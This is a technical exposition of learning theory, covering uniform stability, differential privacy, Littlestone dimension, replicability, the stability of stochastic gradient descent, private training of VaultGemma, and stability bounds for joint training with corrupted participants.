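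## Which problems can be learned under each condition

Uniform stability and differential privacy both restrict how an algorithm may use its data, so a learning problem might have no accurate algorithm that meets them. For yes-or-no rules, we know exactly when this happens. Every learnable class of rules has an accurate learner that is uniformly stable. Differential privacy rules out many learnable classes, including one as simple as cut-offs on a line.

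To learn a class of rules means to return, with probability at least 1 − β, a rule whose error rate is at most α above that of the best rule in the class. The learner sees n examples and must succeed for every distribution P. In the realizable case, some rule in the class labels every example correctly. In the agnostic case, there may be no such rule.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

A threshold rule outputs 1 if a number x is at least t, and 0 otherwise. The class of all threshold rules has VC dimension 1, because a rule can output either value at any single point, but no rule outputs 1 at x₁ and 0 at x₂ if x₁ < x₂. Without any stability requirement, we can learn a class if and only if its VC dimension v is finite. This takes about v/α² examples, or v/α in the realizable case.

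The Littlestone dimension comes from online learning, described as a game between a learner and an opponent. In each round, the opponent names a point x, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent then announces the true label. The opponent can choose any labels, as long as at least one rule in the class fits all of them. The Littlestone dimension m is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on every deterministic learner.

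For thresholds, the opponent can use binary search. Each round, it names the middle of the range where t could still lie and announces the label that the learner didn't predict, which halves the range. If x is a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, this forces 19 mistakes. If x can be any real number between 0 and 1, the opponent can keep halving the range forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

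Some infinite classes have a small Littlestone dimension. One example is the class of rules that output 1 on a linear subspace of dimension at most d and 0 elsewhere. A learner can output 1 exactly on the span of the positive examples it has seen. It then errs only when a positive example lies outside that span, and each such error adds a dimension to the span, so it makes at most d mistakes. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) uses this argument to show that the VC and Littlestone dimensions of this class are both exactly d. The VC dimension of a class is never larger than its Littlestone dimension.

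### A stable learner for every VC class

Under the 0–1 loss, a deterministic classifier that uses its data has γ = 1, so a stable learner has to randomise its predictions. Dagan and Feldman (2020), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, prove that this is enough. For every class of finite VC dimension v, there is a learner with uniform stability γ that needs

n = O( v log(1/α)/(γα) + (v + log(1/β))/α² )

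examples, even in the agnostic case. To predict the label of a point x, it does the following:

1. Pick a random subset T containing γn/2 of the training examples.

2. For each pattern of answers that the class can produce on T, keep one rule with that pattern and discard the rest. If T contains 500 different numbers, this leaves 501 of the infinitely many thresholds.

3. Count the mistakes that each remaining rule makes on all n examples. Choose a rule at random, with probability proportional to e^(−γ·mistakes/8).

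4. Answer with the chosen rule's label for x.

Swapping one training example can affect the list of rules only if T contains that example, which happens with probability γ/2. When the list is fixed, step 3 is the exponential mechanism with privacy parameter γ/4, so the swap changes the probability of each answer by at most another γ/2, for a total of at most γ.

The learner is accurate because T is large enough that, with high probability, two rules that agree on T agree on nearly all of the data. The list therefore contains a rule almost as good as the best one in the class, and it is short enough for the random choice to pick a good rule. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, for example, T has 500 examples, and neighbouring thresholds on the list differ on about 0.2% of the data on average. The random choice among these 501 thresholds adds at most 0.05 to the expected training error.

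Dagan and Feldman also prove that any stable learner with expected error α needs at least (v − 1)/(8γα) examples, even in the realizable case, so their upper bound is tight up to logarithms. When γ = α, both terms of the upper bound are about v/α², which is the number of examples agnostic learning needs even without the stability requirement. Earlier methods averaged models trained on about 1/γ separate parts of the data and needed v/(γα²) examples. With v = 10 and α = γ = 0.05, they would need 80,000 examples instead of 4,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

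### Releasing predictions instead of the rule

This learner would not be private if it published the rule it chose. For instance, the thresholds on its list might lie exactly at the training points in T, in which case the published threshold would be somebody's data. But many systems, such as credit scoring services, never publish their models and only answer questions about individual cases. Dwork and Feldman defined a guarantee for this setting in 2018. A learner has (ε, δ)-private predictions if

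Pr[A(S) answers y at x] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) answers y at x] + δ

for all neighbouring datasets S and S′, every point x and every label y. This is differential privacy for a single answer. If we set ε = 0, it becomes uniform stability δ under the 0–1 loss, so the two conditions differ only in whether they measure the change by a factor or by a difference.

Dagan and Feldman convert a bound on the difference between two probabilities into a bound on their ratio. They run their stable learner with γ = εα/2 and flip its answer with probability α. Each label then has probability at least α, so changing one training example, which shifts that probability by at most εα/2, multiplies it by at most 1 + ε/2. The flips add at most α to the error. This method needs about v/(εα²) examples. A more complicated algorithm needs about v²/(εα) + v/α², which is fewer when α is below 1/v. The best known lower bound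 is about v/(εα) + v/α².

The privacy guarantee weakens as people ask for more predictions. A binary search could locate a threshold among a million possible values with about 20 predictions. At ε = 0.1 per prediction, basic composition gives a total of ε = 2. Publishing the whole rule gives away every possible prediction at once, and no finite amount of data makes that private for thresholds on an infinite domain.

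### Why thresholds are the obstacle

For pure differential privacy we can show this in a few lines, at least for a learner that must return a threshold. Let x be a whole number from 1 to N. For each t from 2 to N, consider a population in which half the examples are (t − 1, 0) and the other half are (t, 1). Every threshold other than t is wrong at least half the time, so an accurate learner returns t with probability at least 1 − β. We can turn any dataset into any other with n replacements. By group privacy, the learner therefore returns t with probability at least (1 − β)e^(−εn) on every dataset. This holds for all N − 1 values of t, and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

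n ≥ ln((N − 1)(1 − β))/ε.

With N = 1,000,000, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the learner needs at least 138 examples. If N is infinite, no number of examples is enough. Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) recount in *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* that the number of examples needed under pure privacy is of order log N, even if the learner may return rules that are not thresholds.

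When δ > 0, this argument fails because the additive terms in group privacy are much larger than e^(−εn). Approximate privacy helps a great deal, but not on an infinite domain. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) proves that a private learner for thresholds on N points needs at least order log* N examples, where log* N is the number of times we have to take the base-2 logarithm before the result is at most 1. It grows extremely slowly, and is only 5 for N = 2^65,536, but it has no upper limit.

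Their proof has to cover learners that return any rule at all, including ones that look nothing like thresholds:

1. They use Ramsey's theorem, which finds regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure. It provides a subset of the domain on which the chance that the learner answers 1 at x depends almost entirely on how many training points lie to the left of x. To find the size of this subset, we take the logarithm of N about n times.

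2. Take a sample from this subset in which the lower half of the points have label 0 and the upper half have label 1. For an accurate learner, the chance of answering 1 must rise from about 1/3 to about 2/3 as x moves from left to right. Somewhere it must jump by at least 1/(4n) as x passes a single training point.

3. Slide that training point along a wide gap between its two neighbours. All the resulting datasets differ in one example, so the learner's output distributions on them must be close. But the jump moves with the point.

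4. Average the answers from about n² log n independent runs on one of these datasets. The jump is now visible, and binary search finds it, which reveals where the training point is. By privacy, the search must also have at least a small probability of returning that position on each of the other datasets. These probabilities add up to at most 1, which limits the number of possible positions to 2^(O(n² log² n)).

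If N is too large for n, the subset in step 1 has more positions than step 4 allows, so n must be at least of order log* N.

The theorem requires δ to be small, of order 1/(n² log n). Without such a condition it would be false, because an algorithm could pick √n of its examples at random and run an ordinary learner on them. Swapping one example can affect the output only if that example is picked, which happens with probability 1/√n. The algorithm is therefore (0, 1/√n)-differentially private, and it learns every class of finite VC dimension, but it may publish some people's complete records every time. Wang and colleagues had already noted that the set of privately learnable problems depends on how fast δ must shrink.

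Thresholds also limit private learning of other classes. By a theorem of Saharon Shelah, any class of Littlestone dimension m contains ⌊log₂ m⌋ rules that behave like thresholds on some ⌊log₂ m⌋ points. Alon and colleagues conclude that a private learner for the class needs at least order log* m examples, so a class with infinite Littlestone dimension has no private learner. Linear classifiers with real-valued features are one such class, since a threshold is a linear classifier in one dimension. They can still be learned privately if we assume a margin, meaning that no examples lie close to the boundary.

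### Finite Littlestone dimension is enough

*An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Bun, Livni and Moran, 2020) proves the converse. Together, the two theorems show that we can learn a class under approximate differential privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. These are also exactly the classes we can learn online, where an opponent picks the examples and there is no privacy requirement.

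The proof uses global stability, which means the learner returns one particular rule with probability at least η when it trains on a fresh sample. One can find such a rule by taking an online learner that makes at most m mistakes and running it on a random sample.

- If it often makes m mistakes, it must have found the correct rule by then, since otherwise the opponent could force another mistake. The same rule therefore comes up often.
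- If it usually makes fewer, run it on two samples and compare the final rules. If they often agree, we have again found a frequent rule. If not, choose a point where they disagree and guess its label. Half the time the guess is right, and showing this example to the run that got it wrong forces one more mistake.

After at most m rounds of this, some rule must be frequent, and we can select it with the kind of private vote that turns total variation stability into privacy. But each round doubles the number of runs, and all the guesses have to be right, so η is only about 2^(−2^m). The number of examples needed therefore grows doubly exponentially with m.

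Later work reduced this cost to roughly m⁶ and, in Lyu (2025), *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited*, to m⁵. In October 2026, Moran and Yan reached

n = O( (m log(m/(αεδ)) + log(1/β))/(αε) )

for the realizable case. Their method is easiest to see for subspaces. The candidates are all subspaces of dimension at most d that some of the positive examples span. The algorithm chooses among them at random, favouring subspaces that contain many positive examples but also giving a bonus of 1 + (2/ε) ln(8/δ) for every dimension a subspace does without. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bonus is about 32.8, so an extra dimension is worthwhile only if it covers at least 33 more examples.

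This bonus makes the algorithm private. If we remove one example, some candidate V may disappear because the remaining examples no longer span it. The remaining examples in V then span a subspace with one dimension fewer, which contains all but one of the examples that were in V. The bonus made V at most δ/8 times as likely as this smaller subspace. The candidates that can disappear therefore have a total probability below about δ, which the definition allows. For a general class, Moran and Yan construct a rank that takes the place of the missing dimensions.

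### How many examples privacy costs

Thresholds on N points have Littlestone dimension about log₂ N, but they can be learned privately from far fewer examples. Cohen, Lyu and colleagues give a private learner that needs only about log* N examples, which matches the lower bound up to smaller factors. Several researchers conjectured that every class can be learned privately with a number of examples polynomial in v and log* m.

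*Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (Stemmer and Tsfadia, November 2026) disproves the conjecture by constructing classes of VC dimension 2 for which every private learner with ε = 1 and δ = n^(−1.1) needs order m log m examples. So the bound of Moran and Yan is the best possible in terms of m, even when the VC dimension is only 2.

The difficulty comes from a puzzle about a hidden chain of about m sets of words, each contained in the next. Every example names one set from the chain, and the task is to name any word in the largest set. Without privacy, one example is enough, since every word in the named set also belongs to the largest one. Suppose we hide the examples that name one of the sets. Even if we know the rest of the chain, about m⁴ sets could fill the gap, and each would add different new words. The chance of naming a word that first appears in the hidden set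 is then at most about 1/m⁴. About n/m of the n examples name any given set, so under differential privacy, restoring them can raise this chance by a factor of at most roughly e^(n/m). A correct answer must first appear in one of the m sets, so their chances have to add up to nearly 1, which requires n to be of order m log m. Stemmer and Tsfadia then encode the puzzle as a classification problem.

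The table gives the order of n when accuracy, γ and ε are fixed and δ = 1/n³. It ignores constants and, in the first row, smaller factors. The lower bounds for private learning hold only if δ shrinks in a similar way as n grows.

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Uniformly stable | Approximately private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on N points | 1 | log₂ N | constant | log* N |
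| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | infinite | constant | impossible |
| Subspaces of dimension at most d | d | d | d | between d and d log d |
| Classes of Stemmer and Tsfadia | 2 | m | constant | m log m |

Pure privacy is even stricter than approximate privacy. Alon and colleagues cite classes of Littlestone dimension 2 that approximately private algorithms can learn but purely private ones can't.

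### Convex problems

VC and Littlestone dimension apply only to yes-or-no rules. For general losses, Wang and colleagues prove that we can learn a problem under pure differential privacy exactly when some private algorithm brings the training loss close to its minimum as n grows. Privacy already keeps the generalisation gap small, so a low training loss is enough to ensure learning. This isn't true without privacy, as in the lookup table example.

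Bounded convex problems with d parameters have both stable and private learners, but the error of these learners falls at different rates. In the following example, each z is a vector of length 1, and the model w is a vector of length at most 1. The loss is (1 − ⟨w, z⟩)/2, which is 0 if w = z and 1 if w = −z.

A stable learner can use the regularised minimiser. The loss has Lipschitz constant 1/2, so γ is at most 1/(2λn), and the penalty adds at most λ/2 to the expected loss. With λ = 1/√n, the expected loss is at most 1/√n above the best possible, in any number of dimensions.

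For a private learner, we can add noise to the average of the examples. Swapping one example moves this average by at most 2/n, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 2√(2 ln(1/δ))/(εn) in each coordinate makes it private. The learner returns the vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the noisy average. Its excess loss is at most the distance between the noisy average and the population mean, which is on average at most

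1/√n + σ√d = 1/√n + 2√(2d ln(1/δ))/(εn).

With n = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bounds on the excess loss are:

| Parameters d | Stable | Private |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.115 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 1.06 |

In the last row, the noise overwhelms the average, and the private bound is useless. But the extra term shrinks as 1/n, so with a million examples the private bound for a million parameters is about 0.012.

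For general convex Lipschitz losses, the best possible rates are of order 1/√n without privacy and 1/√n + √d/(εn) with it, apart from a factor that depends on δ. Privacy adds little to the error as long as d is well below ε²n.

### Replicability and other relatives of privacy

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one example. Several newer conditions compare two entirely separate samples from the same population:

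- Replicability, which Impagliazzo and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires that two runs on independent samples with the same random seed return exactly the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ.
- Perfect generalisation requires that, on nearly every sample, the distribution of outputs is (ε, δ)-close to a reference distribution that depends only on the population.
- Total variation indistinguishability, the kind of stability that Blanc and colleagues convert into privacy, requires that the output distributions on two independent samples are close on average.

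These conditions allow us to learn the same classes as approximate privacy, although they look much more demanding. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) collects the known results. If the set of possible x is countable, a class has a replicable learner exactly when it has an approximately private one, and exactly when it has one with total variation indistinguishability. If the set is finite, perfect generalisation and bounded max-information are also equivalent to these. Such learners exist exactly when the class has finite Littlestone dimension. The equivalence concerns which classes can be learned, so a particular private algorithm need not be replicable. Pure differential privacy belongs to a smaller family, in which the reference distribution must be the same for every population.

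In *Stability Is Stable* (2023), Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues give explicit conversions for statistical tasks with finitely many possible outputs. To make a replicable algorithm private, they run it on about log(1/δ)/ε separate samples, using the same random seed each time, and take a private vote among the outputs.

The other direction costs more. Suppose a private algorithm uses n examples with ε = 1.

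1. Draw N examples and run the algorithm on n of them, chosen at random. A swap now matters with probability only n/N, so ε falls to about n/N.

2. The max-information between the output and the N examples stays bounded if ε is at most about 1/√N. This requires N to be about n², so 1,000 examples become a million.

3. With bounded max-information, two independent samples usually give similar output distributions. To get identical outputs, both runs read the same random list of pairs (y, u), where y is a possible output and u is a number between 0 and 1. Each run returns the first y whose probability is at least u. If the two distributions are close, both runs usually stop at the same pair.

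For some problems, replicability requires about the square of the number of examples that differential privacy requires. Suppose we want to estimate the biases of d coins, and each example is an independent toss of all d coins. We need about log d examples with no stability requirement, about √d with differential privacy and about d with replicability. For 10,000 coins, that is roughly 100 examples for privacy and 10,000 for replicability.

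The search in step 3 can also be extremely slow. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues show that under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is no efficient way to convert private algorithms into replicable ones. In their counterexample, the data are many different encryptions of the same secret bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit. A private algorithm can pick one of the encryptions and re-encrypt it with fresh randomness. A replicable algorithm would have to output the same encryption almost every time. Anyone with the public key could find out which encryption it returns for 0 and which for 1, and then use the algorithm to decrypt messages.

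The computational gap is narrower for some natural problems. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gives the first efficient replicable learner for parities that works under every distribution in the realizable case. A parity rule outputs whether the number of 1s in a fixed set of positions is odd. Efficient private learners for parities already existed, but parities are hard to learn for any algorithm that relies only on statistical queries.

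Replicable learning can require more examples than ordinary learning, even when some rule fits the data perfectly. In *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) construct finite classes H for which replicable learning needs about (log |H|)^1.5/α examples, whereas ordinary learning never needs more than about (log |H|)/α.

### Why uniform stability is not in this family

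Thresholds on the rational numbers between 0 and 1 have VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension. Dagan and Feldman's algorithm learns them with uniform stability, but no learner for them is private, replicable or indistinguishable in total variation. Uniform stability is therefore not equivalent to any of these three conditions.

The conditions in the family apply to the whole rule, whereas uniform stability under the 0–1 loss considers one point at a time. Rules with thresholds 0.5000 and 0.5001 disagree only on a tiny interval. A learner whose thresholds vary this little from run to run can give nearly the same distribution of answers at every fixed x. But the two thresholds are still different outputs, and on an infinite domain a learner can't make the same exact threshold likely on every sample.

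Total variation stability on neighbouring datasets is also outside the family, because the algorithm that trains on √n randomly chosen examples satisfies it with τ = 1/√n and learns every VC class.

### Approximate replicability

*Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) studies three weaker forms of replicability that don't require exact agreement, and shows that each allows us to learn every class of finite VC dimension, including thresholds.

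Pointwise replicability requires that, for every fixed x, two runs with the same seed give x the same label with probability above 1 − ρ. It is to replicability what private prediction is to privacy. To see why it's achievable, suppose we run an ordinary learner about 1/ρ² times on separate samples and record the share of runs that label x as 1. Repeating this on fresh samples changes the share by only about ρ. If we use the same random threshold both times and label x as 1 when the share exceeds it, the two labels differ only when the threshold falls between the two shares, which happens with probability about ρ. The full algorithm treats very common values of x separately. On countable domains, it needs about v/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴) examples in the agnostic case, and the first term is unavoidable.

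Approximate replicability requires that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the two rules disagree on at most a fraction γ of the population. Here γ is a disagreement rate, not the uniform stability parameter. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1/γ² + 1/(ρ²α²) examples are enough for thresholds, or around 10,000 when all three parameters are 0.1.

Semi-replicability still requires both runs to output the same rule, but the runs share a pool of unlabelled examples. About v/α shared examples are enough if each run also draws about v²/(ρ²α²) labelled examples of its own. The shared pool reduces an infinite class to a short list of rules, much as the subset T does in Dagan and Feldman's learner. With thresholds and a pool of 50 numbers, both runs choose from the same 51 rules, which makes exact agreement possible.

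## Models trained by gradient descent

Most modern models, including large language models, are trained by some form of stochastic gradient descent, which rarely reaches an exact minimum. To find γ for this method, we have to follow two training runs on neighbouring datasets and see how far they diverge.

### Smooth convex losses

The algorithm starts from parameters w₁ that don't depend on the data. At step t, it picks a training example zᵢ at random and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss on it:

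wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ∇ℓ(wₜ, zᵢ),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient and ηₜ is the step size. As before, assume that the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz. Assume also that it is M-smooth, meaning that the gradients at two points differ by at most M times the distance between the points. Hardt and colleagues run the algorithm on S and S′ with the same random choices and track the distance D between the two parameter vectors w and w′.

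1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick the same example. Let g be the difference between their gradients. For a smooth convex loss, ⟨g, w − w′⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/M, so the new squared distance is D² − 2η⟨g, w − w′⟩ + η²‖g‖² ≤ D² − η(2/M − η)‖g‖². If η ≤ 2/M, the step doesn't push the runs apart.

2. With probability 1/n, they pick the example on which S and S′ differ. No gradient is longer than L, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL.

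3. Each step therefore adds at most 2ηₜL/n to the expected distance. After T steps, it is at most (2L/n)(η₁ + … + η_T).

4. The loss at any test point changes by at most L times the distance, so γ ≤ (2L²/n)(η₁ + … + η_T).

With n = 10,000, L = 1 and η = 0.01, γ is at most 0.02 after one pass through the data and at most 0.2 after ten. The proof uses no penalty on large parameters. In the earlier problem with examples of −1 and +1, swapping one example could move the unpenalised minimiser from one end of its interval to the other. The same swap changes the result of one pass of gradient descent by at most 0.02, because training stops long before the swap can have such a large effect.

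If we add a penalty of strength λ, each step on a shared example shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ηλ, so old differences fade. Hardt and colleagues then get γ ≤ 2L²/(λn) however long training lasts. This is the same bound as for the exact regularised minimiser, except that L must include the gradient of the penalty.

These bounds average over the random choice of examples. If the algorithm instead goes through the data in shuffled order, it uses every example exactly once per pass, and the same γ holds for each fixed seed. With 10,000 random picks from 10,000 examples, the most frequently picked example usually comes up six or seven times, which raises γ for a fixed seed to about 0.14. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD*, use a weaker condition that gives each position in the dataset its own γ. Their high-probability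 bound depends on the root mean square of these values, which is about 0.028 here.

### Losses with kinks

The hinge loss of support vector machines is convex but not smooth. Near a kink, two runs can move apart even when they use the same example. For instance, with the loss |w| and step size η = 0.01, runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.009 and 0.009 after one step, which puts them nine times as far apart.

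Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, show that this can happen at every step, but only to a limited extent. Convexity still ensures that ⟨g, w − w′⟩ is never negative, so a step on a shared example adds at most (2ηL)² to the squared distance. The distance itself then grows with √T, and

γ ≤ 2L²η√T + 4L²ηT/n.

For one pass with n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the bound on γ is 2.04, which is useless, compared with 0.02 for a smooth loss. A matching lower bound holds, up to constants, for models with enough parameters (10,000 in this case). Taking many more, much smaller steps reduces the bound. With η = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 passes, γ is at most 0.06.

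Rounding causes a similar problem on computers, which store parameters to limited precision. According to *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026), stochastic gradient descent with rounding can move training runs further apart even when the loss is smooth and convex, if the model has more than one parameter.

### Non-convex losses

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so two runs on either side of a ridge can go down opposite slopes. A step on a shared example can multiply the distance between their parameters by up to 1 + ηM. With η = 0.01 and M = 10, the distance could grow by a factor of about 10⁴¹ after 1,000 steps.

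Hardt and colleagues avoid this growth by letting the step size shrink as c/t. Their proof also uses the fact that the two runs are identical until they first use the swapped example, which happens within the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/n. If it happens later, the steps are already small, and the remaining growth is at most a factor of (T/t₀)^(cM). Choosing the best t₀ gives a γ of order T^(cM/(cM+1))/n.

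The table shows their full bound for n = 10,000 and c = L = 1.

| Smoothness M | One pass | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 4.1 |

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) describes this sensitivity to smoothness, step sizes and training time as a weakness of uniform stability for deep networks.

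### Networks that fit random labels

A better analysis of the same training procedure couldn't solve the whole problem. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers twice with the same settings, once on the true labels and once on random labels. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, when trained without data augmentation or a penalty on the weights.

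| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On CIFAR-10, Inception also fitted random labels when trained with a penalty on the weights, but AlexNet failed to converge with that penalty.

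Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability does not depend on the labels. If a training procedure has uniform stability γ, its expected generalisation gap is at most γ for every distribution, including one with random labels. The Inception network's gap on random labels was about 0.90, so its training procedure has a γ of at least about 0.90 under the 0–1 loss. On the true labels the gap was only 0.14, but no bound that depends on the data only through γ can be below 0.90.

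The experiment is just as much a problem for bounds based on the size of the model class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks don't have a simple model class, even in an effective sense, yet generalise well on natural data. An explanation of why they generalise has to use some property of that data.

### Recent stability bounds for deep networks

Much of the recent work therefore adds assumptions about the network or the data. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that hardly anyone trains with steps of size c/t, because progress is too slow. In the paper's test on CIFAR-10, a network trained with steps of order 1/√t learned faster and ended up more accurate.

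In some networks, including many with ReLU units, which output max(0, x), multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the network's output by c^H. The predicted class then depends only on the direction of the weight vector w. When H = 3, a step of size η changes this direction about as much as a step of size η‖w‖ would if w had length 1. The weights shrink during training, so steps of order 1/√t can change the direction as slowly as steps of order 1/t, and a bound like Hardt and colleagues' applies.

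However, the theorem requires noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half the lowest possible population loss. Some condition like this is unavoidable, since a lower training loss would imply a gap between training and population loss that doesn't vanish. But the condition excludes networks that fit noisy training data perfectly, including those in the random-label experiment.

Earlier stability analyses with the fastest rates needed smooth activation functions, according to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), which extends the theory to deep ReLU networks. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes generalisation bounds as typically vacuous for models with far more parameters than examples. It uses formal verification to compute how much replacing a limited number of training examples could change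 the result of a specific training process, instead of deriving one constant for all datasets.

### Private gradient descent

Adding noise during training avoids the problem of runs drifting apart. Abadi and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch, including each training example with a small probability q.

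2. Compute the gradient for each example separately. If a gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, scale it down to length C. This is called clipping.

3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.

4. Divide by the expected batch size and take a step in the opposite direction.

Swapping one example changes the sum in step 3 by at most 2C, so the noise makes each step differentially private. The gradients have to be clipped before they are summed, because otherwise one huge gradient could dominate the sum. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) identifies computing a separate gradient for each example as the slowest part of the method.

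The parameter update is post-processing, and adaptive composition covers the whole sequence of steps. Random batches strengthen the privacy guarantee because most steps don't use the swapped example. The proof doesn't require the training loss to be convex or smooth. Two runs with the same noise may still end with very different parameters, but privacy implies total variation stability, and therefore uniform stability under every loss between 0 and 1.

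Differential privacy limits how well a network can fit random labels. The network's expected training accuracy is at most e^ε times its expected accuracy on fresh data, plus δ. With ten classes and ε = 2, the limit is about 74%, so the perfect fits in the table are impossible. With ε = 8, differential privacy only rules out expected training errors below about 0.03%.

### VaultGemma

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training satisfied ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

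The unit of privacy matters here because a long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include a document up to seven times. Each copy counts separately, so group privacy for seven copies in seven sequences gives only the weaker guarantee of ε = 14.

The private training used 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch and σ = 0.614. After division by the batch size, the noise vector over a billion parameters is about 0.04C long. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, it would be about 19C long, although the averaged gradient can't be longer than C. Private training therefore needs much larger batches and more computation, as Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement explains.

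The model is also less accurate than ordinary models of similar size:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of longer answers. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. Privacy may not account for the whole difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the older data mixture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

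Google tested its differentially private Gemma model for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. The model produced no exact or approximate copies, whereas every non-private Gemma model tested produced some.

A less demanding option is to use private training only for fine-tuning, but this doesn't protect the original training data. The loss of accuracy varies widely. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), private fine-tuning at ε = 8 reduced accuracy on MNLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another) from 79.5% to 48.3% for LLaMA-3.2-1B, but only from 87.2% to 79.6% for Gemma-2-2B. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 reduced accuracy by at most about two more percentage points.

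### What VaultGemma's ε implies for the gap

VaultGemma's guarantee compares a sequence with a blank one. A replacement takes two such changes, so under the replace-one convention the guarantee becomes ε = 4 and δ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The tight conversion then gives

γ ≤ (e⁴ − 1)/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.96,

which says almost nothing about a loss between 0 and 1. Even without the adjustment, ε = 2 gives 0.76.

We can get a much better bound from the training settings. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. If training drew on all of them, each sequence had probability q ≈ 0.00004 of being in a given batch.

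1. For one step, the average privacy loss between a sequence and a blank is at most q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁸.

2. Over 100,000 steps, these averages add up to at most 0.0022.

3. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half this sum, or about 0.033. For a replacement, it is at most twice that.

So γ is at most about 0.066 for every loss between 0 and 1. The bound from ε is much weaker because ε also has to cover outputs with probabilities as low as about 10⁻¹⁰, which hardly affect an average loss. Turning γ into a bound on the gap still requires independent examples, and sequences cut from the same document are not independent.

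### Noise and corrupted participants

In private gradient descent on a single computer, noise can only help the privacy-based bound on the gap. In the joint training that Boudou and colleagues analysed in July 2026, noise can also help corrupted participants. If up to f of the K participants may be corrupted, the server averages only the K − f updates that agree best, meaning the set whose largest variance in any direction is smallest.

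For smooth convex losses, they bound γ, up to constants, by

ηL²T · (1/N + √κ + √κ · (σ/L) · √(1 + d/(K − f))).

Here N is the total number of honest examples, d is the number of parameters, σ is now the standard deviation of the noise that each participant adds, and κ measures how far corrupted updates can pull the server's average. Without corrupted participants, κ = 0 and the bound reduces to that of Hardt and colleagues. It then doesn't depend on σ, because both runs can use the same noise. With corrupted participants, noise spreads out the honest updates, so a malicious update can be more extreme before the server rejects it.

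Boudou and colleagues construct a two-phase attack to show that this effect is real. The corrupted participants first watch the honest updates to work out whether a particular example is in the data, then send a harmful update only if they conclude that it is. The resulting instability is at least the chance of detecting the example multiplied by the damage done. More noise increases the damage but makes detection less likely, which is why stability first worsens and then improves.

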